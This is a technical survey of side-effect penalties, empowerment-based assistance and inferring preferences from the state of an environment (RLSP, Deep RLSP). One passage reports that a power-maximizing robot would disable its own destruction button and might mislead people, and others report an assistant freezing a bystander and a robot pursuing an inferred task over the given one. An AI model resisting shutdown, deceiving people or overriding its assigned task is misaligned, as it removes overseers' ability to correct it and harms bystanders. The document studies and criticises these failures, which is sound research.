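A cleaning robot has mopped the kitchen, and its stated reward depends on how clean the floor stays. It locks the door as it leaves and keeps the only key. The people in the house can no longer cook, but a penalty on the robot's own loss of ability is close to zero. The robot can still reach every state of the kitchen, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is exactly zero. The locked door adds one step to each future task in the kitchen, which reduces the task's attainable value by 10% if the discount factor is 0.9. The robot would lose far more ability by giving the key to the homeowner.

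The robot's abilities are a fair substitute for other people's if it will do whatever they ask, because it can then open the door or cook the meal for them. This works poorly if people want to do things themselves, or if the robot's battery is flat when they need it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make the same criticism of relative reachability and AUP, which both measure lost options "from the agent's perspective".

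### Counting other people's future reward

The most direct correction is to put other people's value functions into the formula, as Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues did in *Be Considerate* (2021). In their basic set-up, an agent first does its task alone. Once it has finished, other people or agents act in the environment it has left behind, each following a fixed policy. On the last step of its task, the agent receives

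$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's stated reward and $s'$ is the state it leaves the environment in. $V(s')$ is the reward someone else can expect to collect from that state, and $P(V)$ is the probability of each such value function. On earlier steps the agent receives only $\alpha_1 r_1$. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, called caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward counts relative to everyone else's.

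The basic future-task reward is the special case in which there is no discounting, $\alpha_1$ is 1, and every $V$ is the agent's own attainable value for reaching some goal state, with $\alpha_2$ in place of β. It therefore suits an agent that expects nobody else to act after it. If the residents' value functions replace the robot's, locking the kitchen reduces the value of every task in it to zero, so the robot has a reason to leave the door open.

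The formula also rewards the agent for making other people better off. To penalise only harm, Alamdari and colleagues replace the sum with

$$\sum_{V} P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. In a deterministic environment without discounting, this includes the filtered future-task reward as a special case, but with the starting state as the baseline. The usual motive to interfere under that baseline doesn't arise here, because nobody else acts until the agent has finished. The agent may still harm someone and then do her just enough good to make up for it.

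The agent receives the extra term only at the end, so if it expects the term to be very negative, it could avoid it by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy does finish if there is no discounting, every step gives a negative reward, and some policy always reaches an end. Under these conditions, never finishing would add up to an infinitely negative reward.

### What consideration costs

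Alamdari and colleagues tested these rewards in small grids. In Craft-World, modelled on Minecraft, two agents enter one after the other, and each has to make a box using wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. Each step reduces an agent's reward by 1. With $\alpha_2$ at zero, the first agent leaves with the key, and the second cannot make its box. With a small positive weight, the first agent drops the key at a storage point before leaving. With a larger weight, it also carries spare materials to the factory and leaves the key near the entrance, which reduces its own reward by an extra 12. The two agents' combined reward is highest at intermediate weights. At higher weights, the first agent takes on work that the second could have done with the same or a smaller loss of reward.

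In another version, both agents work at the same time, and the first receives a share of the second's reward at every step.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key leaves the first agent 1 worse off and the second 90 better off, so the first agent will return it if it gives the second agent's outcome any weight above 1/90. At weights above 1, the first agent also lets the second use the key first, which leaves the first 8 worse off and the second 8 better off, so the total doesn't change.

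The acting agent can also give each person a different weight. In one grid, three agents walk to an exit. One of them owns a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 whenever somebody crosses it. The acting agent walks through the garden if it gives the owner no weight and goes around it if her weight is 1. If her weight is 10, it also gives up 50 to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too.

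When the others' interests differ, the result depends on the form of the reward. In another grid, several agents enter at different points, and each wants to play with a doll. An acting agent that maximises the average value moves the doll closer to most of the others. If it maximises the lowest value, it puts the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. If it counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

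### When the list of people is wrong

The agents in these experiments had correct information about the others. That is a lot of information, because a value function reflects what a person wants, what she can do and how she will behave. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers could get it by watching the environment, running simulations or crowdsourcing, but they do not try these methods. They warn that if the distribution is wrong, designers may believe that a policy protects people's wellbeing when it does not.

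A small change to another of their experiments shows how this could happen. An agent picks up the only key to a mail room, collects a package and has to leave the key in one of three places. It can enter every room, so it could always get the key back. But of five other agents who may need the key, only two can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2, and all five can use the common area. The agent's reward is $\alpha_2$ times the share of the others who can get the key, minus 1 for each step it takes. When $\alpha_2$ is 1, it leaves the key in Room 1, the nearest place. When $\alpha_2$ is 5, raising the share from 40% to 80% adds 2 to the reward, so it goes to Room 2. When $\alpha_2$ is 25, raising the share from 80% to 100% adds 5, so it goes to the common area.

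If the designer forgets the agent who cannot enter Room 2, leaving the key in that room serves everyone on the list, and no value of $\alpha_2$ will make the agent move it to the common area. If the designer instead assumes that everybody can enter every room, the agent leaves the key in Room 1. A higher weight makes the agent do more for the people on the list, as the designer has described them, and nothing for anyone else. Maximising the lowest value would remove the need for probabilities, but a single absurd value function on the list could then determine what the agent does.

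An agent could also estimate other people's values by imagining itself in their place. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) estimate another agent's reward as the reward the first agent would get if the two swapped positions. This works only if both care about some of the same things, so an agent with no interest in gardens would see no harm in crossing one.

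### Human influence without a model of goals

Other researchers have tried to avoid needing such information by preserving or increasing people's influence over events, whatever they want to do with it. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) proposes an agent that maximises the number of states another agent can reach, for example by opening a door. The future-task reward also counts every state equally, but it measures the agent's own abilities instead of another agent's.

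Most of this research measures people's empowerment in bits. In a deterministic environment, someone who can bring about eight distinguishable futures has three bits of empowerment. In *AvE* (2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues had an assistant increase an estimate of the user's empowerment, and compared this with inferring the user's goal. Inference worked better when the list of candidate goals was short and correct, but empowerment could raise people's success rate significantly when the list was long or wrong.

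Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

The term $I(a_t; s^+ \mid s_t)$ is the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state, which measures how much knowing the action helps to predict that state. The algorithm needs no distribution over her goals, but the proof that it helps her assumes that all reward functions on a certain scale are equally likely. The proof also assumes that she can eventually reach every state and that she tends to choose better actions more often. Under these assumptions, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, the square root of her effective empowerment is at most a constant times the reward she achieves, averaged over all the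 possible reward functions. The bound therefore guarantees little to a person with one particular goal.

Myers and colleagues tested the method with simulated people. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, it scored 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 39 for one that inferred the cook's reward. In another kitchen, it scored 8.4 and the others about 6.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to a coding assistant. Its rationale is that programmers make few choices when typing boilerplate, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where a decision begins. The assistant was trained on the longest continuations to which a language model assigned a high enough probability. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would enjoy using it more than an untrained model that could suggest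 up to 20 tokens at a time. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% for the other model, and deleted less of what they had accepted. Its suggestions were about half as long, which may explain part of the preference. But in simulations it also helped to solve more problems than an untrained model limited to ten tokens, so brevity probably isn't the only reason. The method never specifies a goal, but predicting what a programmer will type next still involves guessing what she wants.

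### Influence over things that matter

A robot that maximises a person's empowerment can give her influence that doesn't help her reach her goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has three steps and one of four possible goals. A robot can either make the goals available or give her a board of seven switches that affect none of them. With the board, she has eight choices at each step, counting doing nothing, so there are 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals available, she can reach one of the four at any of three steps or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore gives her the board, which leaves her unable to reach her goal, whichever of the four it is.

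Heitzig and Potham therefore put possible goals back into the measure. They define the power of person $h$ in state $s$ as

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

where $C_h(s,g)$ is the discounted probability that she would reach goal $g$ if she pursued it, according to a model of how people behave. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. If ζ is 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit and a choice between two coin tosses is worth nothing. The robot has no beliefs about her actual goal. Every possible goal counts equally, so this is again a uniform distribution, although the designer still decides what belongs on the list.

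*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) tested an earlier version of this measure. A locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal, and the robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way, the reverse of what the cleaning robot did. This result is encouraging, but the test used only one small grid.

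Their analysis of other simple cases is less reassuring. The robot will usually let people pause it, but for most settings it will disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. AUP discourages an agent from protecting its own existence, but here the robot's survival counts toward what people can do. The robot might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot does such things only when they increase human power as the formula measures it, so it is unclear whether this behavior is undesirable. But people would need the button most if the formula turned out to be wrong.

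### Unwanted options and other people's options

A person may also want something that reduces her options. Myers and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Having a child limits the kinds of holiday a family can take, but nobody wants an assistant that stops people from having children. Effective empowerment only partly addresses this objection. It gives little credit for options a person would never use, but if she has made up her mind and always acts the same way in a given situation, her action there carries no information, so the assistant gets no credit for helping her at that point.

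People can also approve of things that reduce their control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Some of these users may have been glad to hand over a decision, and others may not have noticed what they were giving up, but it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

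Giving one person more options can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 randomly generated grids. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to help with the user's inferred goal, then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

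| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses: user's empowerment | Bystander loses: user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that pursued the inferred goal froze the bystander to keep them out of the user's way. These figures also depend on using a random assistant for comparison. In one grid, the bystander starts behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box there. This counts as a loss because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, but it would not count as one if the comparison were with doing nothing.

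In a further test, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the others. The user earned significantly less reward.

A plain sum lets a large gain for one person outweigh another's loss. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that limits this:

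$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have one bit each. The sum inside the logarithm is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them loses her last bit, her term alone becomes 1, so no gain for the other can make up for it. But the protection weakens as the number of beneficiaries grows. With three people, the sum starts at 1.5, and taking one person's last bit increases $P$ if the other two end up with more than two bits each. Ruling out such a trade when 1,000 beneficiaries start with one bit each would require a ξ of about 10.

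To handle conflicts between preserving people's options and giving them what they want, Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting goals by probabilities that the robot updates as it learns about people, instead of counting all goals equally. A couple's evident wish for a child could then count for more than the holidays they would give up. The faster the robot learned, the more it would shift from protecting every option to acting like an assistant that pursues its best guess of what people want. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested this.

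## Reading preferences from the state and adding them to the stated reward

A robot can learn something about what people want before it watches anyone or asks any questions, because people have usually been living in the place where it starts work. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, give the example of walking into a room that contains an elaborate house of cards. Most visitors would move more carefully, even though they have probably never been in that situation and nobody has told them to. Somebody must have put a lot of effort into stacking the cards, and people rarely do that for things they don't care about.

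A vase stays whole as long as everybody walks around it. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) use this to infer what Alice wants from the intact vase in her room. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over at some point while crossing the room. She therefore probably wants it whole. The argument needs a busy room, since a vase that nobody passes will survive whatever anyone thinks of it. It also applies only to things that take some care to keep as they are. A vase gathers dust under almost any preferences Alice might have, so a dusty vase is no sign that she likes dust.

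### From a reward to the state of a room

Reward learning by simulating the past (RLSP) turns this argument into a calculation. For any candidate reward, the algorithm works out how likely the room would be to end up in the state the robot finds if Alice had been acting on that reward. It then looks for the reward that makes that state most likely.

The candidates are weighted sums of features, which are numbers that describe a state, such as how many vases are broken or whether somebody is standing on a carpet:

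$$R(s) = \theta_1 f_1(s) + \theta_2 f_2(s) + \dots$$

The features $f$ are fixed in advance, and the weights θ are what the algorithm has to find.

Next comes a model of how Alice acts. Shah and colleagues assume that she is noisily rational, so she usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones:

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_t(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_t(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q_t(s,a)$ is the value to Alice of taking action $a$ at time $t$, counting rewards up to the moment the robot arrives. The value of each later state is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, not the value of the best action there. If one action is worth one unit more than another, she takes it about 2.7 times as often. If all actions are worth the same, she is equally likely to take any of them.

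Suppose Alice has acted for *T* steps, from an unknown or known past state $s_{-T}$ up to the state $s_0$ that the robot observes. The probability of one particular history is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability that Alice chose the action she did and the probability that the environment responded as it did. The robot has not seen the history, so the algorithm adds up all the histories that end in $s_0$:

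$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A toy case shows how this works. Suppose Alice passes a vase once per step and can walk either around it or through it. The only feature is whether the vase is broken, and a broken vase stays broken. The model then gives these probabilities that the vase is still whole:

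| Alice's reward per step with a broken vase | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 27% | 5% | under 0.0001% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| −1 | 73% | 61% | 43% |
| −3 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

After one step, a whole vase is weak evidence that Alice strongly dislikes broken vases, because it is only about twice as likely if she does than if she is indifferent. After ten steps, it is almost a thousand times as likely.

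In this example the probability keeps rising as the penalty for a broken vase grows, so no finite weight fits best. Shah and colleagues therefore add a Gaussian prior, which favours weights near zero. With a standard deviation of 1, the best weight is −0.73 after two steps and −1.16 after ten. The evidence determines the sign of the weight, but its size depends partly on the prior, and this matters later when the inferred reward is weighed against another reward.

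### Improving the guess

RLSP finds the weights by gradient ascent: it starts with a guess and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the probability of $s_0$ fastest. For each history that could have led to $s_0$, the algorithm compares the features Alice would have experienced with those expected under the current weights. Features that appear more often in the history than expected gain weight, and features that appear less often lose it. The algorithm averages these changes over all the histories, giving more influence to those that are more probable given $s_0$ and the current weights.

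In the toy case with two steps and a starting weight of zero, the vase is broken for an average of 1.25 steps under the model. The only history consistent with an unbroken vase has zero steps with a broken vase. The gradient is therefore 0 − 1.25 = −1.25, which lowers the weight on broken vases.

The gradient needs a correction in environments that involve chance. Alice picks an action before she knows how it will turn out, so a lucky outcome should not count as something she aimed for. The correction gives less weight to the outcome that happened and more to those that could have happened instead.

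The number of histories grows very fast, with five actions and ten steps already allowing almost ten million sequences, so Shah and colleagues use dynamic programming instead of listing them all. The method moves through time once and stores the probability of being in each state and the gradient accumulated on the way there. It is exact, but it still needs a table of all states.

They also wrote a sampling version that estimates the probability of every candidate reward instead of finding a single best one. It was slower and noisier in early trials, so they did not pursue it, but they note that a full distribution would let a robot act cautiously where it has little evidence.

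### What the robot must already know

All of this requires the robot to know the rules of the environment, such as that broken vases do not mend themselves and that toy trains move on their own. Otherwise it can't tell which features of the room are Alice's doing. Shah has described how a robot without this knowledge could still notice that a house contains many whole vases and no broken ones, and try to keep it that way. But the same habit would lead it to stop people from putting up warning signs near cliffs, because most cliffs have none. Slightly wrong rules can be as bad as none. If the robot does not know that dust settles by itself, it will conclude that Alice went to some trouble to make her vase dusty.

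The features also have to be sensible. If any function from states to numbers could be Alice's reward, the best explanation of $s_0$ would be that she wanted exactly $s_0$. Shah is more worried about the features than about the rules. The rules are facts about the world that a capable system should be able to learn, but a choice of features may already contain a judgement about what matters.

RLSP also assumes that a single person with fixed preferences has been acting in the environment, and that she planned only up to the moment when the robot arrived. The second assumption is false, since Alice will go on living there. If the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it may infer that she likes a living room full of packing boxes. Shah has said there was no good reason for this assumption. He and his colleagues took it from an earlier method for learning from demonstrations, where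 it makes more sense, and noticed the problem when they had almost finished.

The model also doesn't allow for someone who is still finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer a person's reward while she is still learning to act well, but its predictor sees each of her states and actions in turn. A robot that sees only the final room would have a harder time, because it can't tell an arrangement she is trying out from one she has settled on.

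### The combined reward

The inferred reward is not much use alone. Because the algorithm assumes that Alice was trying to reach good states and ended up in $s_0$, the inferred reward is very likely to be highest in $s_0$ itself. A robot that starts there and maximises it will usually do nothing. So Shah and colleagues tested a sum:

$$R_{\text{final}}(s) = R_{\text{inferred}}(s) + w\,R_{\text{stated}}(s)$$

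The number $w$ is RLSP's trade-off weight, which Shah and colleagues write as λ. Raising $w$ puts more weight on the robot's task and less on leaving the room as it was, whereas raising the penalty weight λ does the opposite.

Shah and colleagues compared this robot with three others. The first maximises only the stated reward. The second also receives a deviation penalty for any difference between the present features and those of $s_0$. The third uses relative reachability, without discounting and with inaction as its baseline. The researchers tuned the trade-off for every method that had one, so the results show how each performs with a well-chosen weight. In these first tests, RLSP was also given the past state from which Alice had started.

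| Robot | Vase | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reward only | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Deviation penalty | pass | fail | fail | only at low weights | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | only at low weights | fail | pass |
| RLSP plus stated reward | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

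**Vase.** Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. All three methods that go beyond the stated reward protect the vase. The deviation penalty does so because breaking it would change the number of broken vases, and relative reachability does so because the damage can't be undone. RLSP gives broken vases a negative weight because Alice never walked into the vase. It also wrongly gives carpets a small positive weight, because most routes to the door where she ended up happen to cross one, but this error does no harm here.

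**Toy train.** A train now runs around a track in the room and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the deviation penalty breaks the train immediately, so that it will stay where it was in $s_0$. This is a clear case of interference, caused by using the starting state as the baseline. Relative reachability avoids the mistake because its baseline includes the moving train, and because a broken train can't be mended. RLSP avoids it because the train's position changes constantly whatever Alice does. A preference about the position therefore wouldn't help to explain $s_0$, and RLSP infers a weight of zero for it.

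In the apples environment, three trees grow apples, and a nearby basket that was empty when Alice started now holds two. The stated reward is zero everywhere. RLSP infers that Alice likes apples in the basket and dislikes them on the trees, and the robot continues harvesting. Neither penalty produces any harvesting, but this isn't a defect of the penalties, since a penalty can only discourage actions. It is also debatable whether the RLSP robot's behaviour is a success, since Shah and colleagues admit that a robot that infers tasks this way may carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

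In the batteries environment, Alice has one battery left, and the train stops after ten steps without a new one. In the easy version, the stated reward covers both the purple door and a running train, so the robot only has to follow it. The penalties discourage this because using up a battery is irreversible, but the robot can still proceed if the penalty weight is low enough. In the hard version, the stated reward covers only the door. No penalty weight makes the robot deliver the battery, because even a weight low enough to allow the delivery gives the robot no reason to make it.

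The RLSP robot makes the delivery in both versions. Its mistaken belief that Alice dislikes batteries is harmless only because there is a single battery and the train needs it. If there were many spare batteries, the same belief could give the robot a reason to use them up.

**Far-away vase.** RLSP's one failure results from how it sums over histories. Alice started in a corner and could break the vase only by taking a long detour, and such histories contribute very little to the sum. This is like the toy case without the option of walking through the vase, where the vase would stay intact under any reward.

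The environments were built to show what RLSP can do, so the comparison favors it. Two of the five (apples and the hard batteries environment) require the robot to do something that the stated reward leaves out, which an impact penalty cannot make it do. Relative reachability passes all three of the others, which only test whether the robot avoids damage, and RLSP passes two of them.

### When the past is uncertain

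A real robot would rarely know how a room looked when Alice moved in. Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with all past states equally likely, and the method still worked well. It did better in the room with the far-away vase, because Alice might now have started at the purple door, where the shortest path to her goal goes through the vase. Since she might have had the chance to break it, the intact vase is again evidence of her preferences, and the robot goes around it.

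Uncertainty also corrected the false preference for carpets, because many of the newly possible routes don't cross any. But it weakened some correct inferences. The negative weight on broken vases shrank in the first two rooms, since Alice might never have come near the vase. In the orchard, the basket might already have held an apple or two, which would mean Alice had picked fewer and cared less about them. The robot still harvested apples and delivered the battery.

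The assumed length of Alice's history matters more. Shah and colleagues varied this length, *T*, while keeping the true history fixed. If *T* is too small, the algorithm can infer little, because one or two actions could have served many different goals. The inferred reward is then weak, so the robot falls back on its stated reward and does no worse than it would without inference.

If *T* is too large, inferences about what to leave alone become stronger, but inferences about what to do become weaker or go wrong. In the toy case, a vase that has lasted ten steps is stronger evidence for the robot than one that has lasted two. But somebody who has collected only two apples in 100 steps can't be very interested in apples. The battery case is affected most, because if Alice has been acting for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to put the battery in the train, and no plausible preference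 explains that.

So a designer who mainly wants to prevent damage should err towards assuming a long history, at least in environments like these. Shah and colleagues are cautious about applying this to the real world, where people follow plans that last for years. If the assumed history covers only part of such a plan, the robot might infer a preference for an intermediate stage, and the researchers do not know how serious that would be.

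### The stated reward asks for change

The inferred reward mostly favours things as they are, which Shah calls a "status quo bias" in his doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. But people give robots tasks because they want something to change. Suppose Alice has a messy room and tells the robot to clean it. Nothing about the room suggests that she values tidiness, and a model that assumes she has been arranging it as she liked may even infer that she prefers the mess.

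When the two rewards are added, the trade-off weight determines how such conflicts are resolved. The robot leaves the mess if the weight is too low and throws out whatever is in its way if the weight is too high. There is no principled way to choose the weight, because the two rewards are on unrelated scales. The designer chose the scale of the stated reward, while the scale of the inferred reward comes from the model of Alice's noise and from the prior, as the toy case showed.

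Shah and colleagues also tried a method that looks more principled. RLSP already needs a prior over Alice's weights, so they centred it on the stated reward instead of on zero. The best estimate then reflects both the stated reward and the observed state, and the robot can maximise it without adding the stated reward afterwards.

The two methods are closer than they look. Write the final weights as the stated weights plus a correction δ, and let σ be the standard deviation of the prior. With a trade-off weight of 1, the two methods choose δ to maximise

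$$\text{sum:}\quad \ln p(s_0 \mid \delta) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

$$\text{prior:}\quad \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta_{\text{stated}} + \delta) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Both methods start from the stated reward and add a correction, δ, of limited size. In the sum, δ has to explain the state of the room as the work of someone who was pursuing only δ, whereas with the prior, that person was also pursuing the stated reward.

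The second version handles the messy room badly. Someone who wanted the room clean would probably have cleaned it, so δ has to include a weight against cleanliness, which cancels part of what Alice asked for. The natural explanation is that she wants the room clean but finds cleaning tedious, which is why she has a robot. RLSP can't represent this because its rewards depend only on states, not on how tedious an action is.

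Shah and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of the prior. Centring the prior on the stated reward means assuming that Alice has been pursuing roughly that reward all along. But she states it because she wants a change to a state she has already arranged, so her own reward will differ from it predictably. Making the prior vaguer doesn't fix this, because the final reward would then no longer give the robot an incentive to do its task.

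Shah and colleagues compared the methods in the vase, train and battery environments, varying σ for each. A larger σ lets the inferred part grow, much as a smaller trade-off weight would. With exact planning, the robots often behaved identically, so they also let the robots choose actions with some randomness, which makes small differences in reward visible. The two methods performed very similarly, with some evidence that the sum was slightly more robust. The sum also has the practical advantage of working even if the stated reward uses different features from the inferred one.

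These tests can't show which method deals better with a serious conflict between the two rewards, because in all three environments the robot can satisfy both by taking a different route or running an errand on the way. No test includes a conflict such as a stated reward for cleaning a room that Alice has left dirty.

### Separating her tasks from her background preferences

Part of the conflict is avoidable. When Alice walks to the black door, RLSP infers both that she wants to be at the black door and that she wants the vase whole. Only the second should concern a robot that is on its way to the purple door. Shah and colleagues therefore propose splitting the inferred reward into a task part, which covers what Alice happened to be doing, and a frame part, which covers what she wants left alone whatever she is doing. The name comes from the frame problem. The robot would then maximise

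$$R_{\text{frame}}(s) + w\,R_{\text{stated}}(s)$$

This is close to how Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans divided the true reward into a task part, which the designer supplies, and an environment part, which is inferred from the state.

Observing one person doing one task isn't enough to separate the task from the frame, since both help explain the state of the room. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest observing several people who pursue different tasks but share the same frame, or one person whose tasks change over time. If one resident always heads for the kitchen and another for the garden, and neither ever breaks the vase, then keeping the vase intact belongs in the frame. They also mention treating the frame as a set of constraints and learning those separately, but they tested none of these ideas.

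Even a perfect split would leave some conflicts. Alice might ask the robot to clear the table where the house of cards stands. The frame and the task then conflict over the same object, and no formula for combining them can show whether Alice forgot about the cards or is tired of them. Shah and Krasheninnikov think that the robot should ideally notice such conflicts and ask her. The sampling version of RLSP would help, because it can distinguish features with little evidence from features with strong evidence that contradicts the instruction, and the robot has a different reason to ask about each kind.

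For the same reason, Shah's dissertation uses the state as a starting point. The robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. It forms an initial belief about that reward from the state of the room, then revises it as she gives instructions and answers questions. This could suit a method like Anand and Saisubramanian's adaptive querying, where the robot initially assumes that none of its actions does any harm. A robot that had first looked around the room could start with a better guess and focus its questions on the doubtful cases.

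### What inference gives up

Shah does not see RLSP as a replacement for impact penalties. He would want a penalty to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. Inferring preferences from the state gives up the first two for the sake of the third. It aims only to prevent some bad outcomes without adding to the work of the person in charge, but the robot need not avoid changes that people would welcome.

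He also warns against treating the inferred reward as a complete goal for a powerful system. Unless the model of Alice's mistakes is very good, the robot can't distinguish what she wanted but failed to achieve from what she didn't want, so it can't do better than she did. He thinks the work is valuable mainly for observing that the state contains information about preferences. Simulating the past is one way to extract that information, and probably not the best.

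Penalties on lost options have an advantage over inferred preferences when people benefit from something they did not bring about. Everyone needs oxygen in the atmosphere, for example, but no one put it there, and human activity has if anything made the air slightly worse. A robot that inferred preferences from what people have done might conclude that they are indifferent to the air's composition, or that they would like more carbon dioxide. A penalty on lost options would still discourage the robot from removing the oxygen, because doing so would close off a great many possible futures. As Shah and colleagues say, this advantage hardly matters for a household robot, but it would for a system with effects on a larger scale.

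Shah did not use the test environments for side effects that Krakovna and colleagues had already published, because their starting states do not result from someone pursuing her preferences. The designers placed each box and vase to set a puzzle, so RLSP would very likely fail. Shah considers this a fault of the tests, because they leave out a fact about the real world that a method could exploit. He expects that a version of RLSP with good features and plenty of computing power would solve most of the same problems in a more realistic setting.

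The point is fair, but it leaves no neutral comparison between the two approaches, because the penalties were tested in environments with no history and RLSP in environments designed around one. The far-away vase example also shows that RLSP needs a history in which Alice came close to doing the damage.

Reading preferences from the state may matter less if more direct evidence is available. When asked how RLSP would compare with learning from a year of recordings of many people's behaviour, Shah guessed that the recordings would work better, because they contain far more data and because small errors in the rules or features can badly distort what RLSP infers. But he thought an agent that single-mindedly pursued RLSP's reward might do less damage, since that reward tends to favour leaving things alone.

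### Learning to simulate the past

RLSP needs a table of all states, which rules out anything much larger than a grid. Deep RLSP, which Lindner and Shah describe, replaces the exact sum over histories with a sample of likely ones. It generates each history backwards in time using two neural networks. The inverse policy takes a state and predicts which action the person took just before reaching it. The inverse dynamics model takes that action and the state and predicts the previous state. Alternating between the two yields a history of any length.

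Each update has three steps. The algorithm simulates backwards from $s_0$ to find out what probably happened. It simulates forwards to see what an agent would do under the current reward. Then it changes the weights so that features from the backward runs gain value and those from the forward runs lose it. If φ stands for the features, the direction of change is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

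When the runs look alike, the difference is zero and the weights stop changing. This is the same comparison RLSP makes between what happened and what the reward predicts, but with sampled histories.

An autoencoder learns the features from recordings of an agent that acts at random, so nobody has to choose them. An autoencoder also supplied the auxiliary reward for attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. The inverse dynamics model learns from the same recordings as the features. The inverse policy learns from runs of the current forward policy, so it has to be updated as that policy changes. Forward simulation uses a ready-made simulator, so the algorithm still partly depends on known rules.

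Lindner and Shah tested Deep RLSP in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with jointed robots. They trained a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper to move forward, then gave Deep RLSP only a single state from the trained behaviour. In both cases it learned to move forward, though less well than policies trained directly on the true reward. An earlier method needed 750 human judgements between pairs of video clips to teach the cheetah to run. The single state is informative because it includes the speed of each joint as well as its position, so it shows directly that the robot is moving.

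Lindner and Shah also took states from behaviours that would be hard to describe in a reward function, such as the cheetah balancing on its front leg. From one balancing state, Deep RLSP learned a recognisable version of the behaviour, although the balance is poor and the head sometimes touches the ground. No true reward for balancing exists, so they judged the result by watching videos.

This result tests only half of the method for avoiding side effects. The simulated person and the robot were the same cheetah, so the robot could copy the inferred behaviour directly and never had to combine an inferred reward with a task of its own. Lindner and Shah list combining the two as an open problem, along with learning safety constraints such as not breaking the vase, which they consider promising but did not try. They also doubt that such simple ways of learning features and inverse models would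 work for much larger environments or real robots.

### Robots that tidy up

The recent work closest to RLSP is research on tidying. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people each arrange six sets of household objects in a pantry, fridge, cabinet, dresser or display shelf. They then hid some of the objects in each of the 432 arrangements to create 110,000 test cases. A model is given a partial arrangement, and sometimes earlier arrangements by the same person, and has to put the missing objects where that person had put them.

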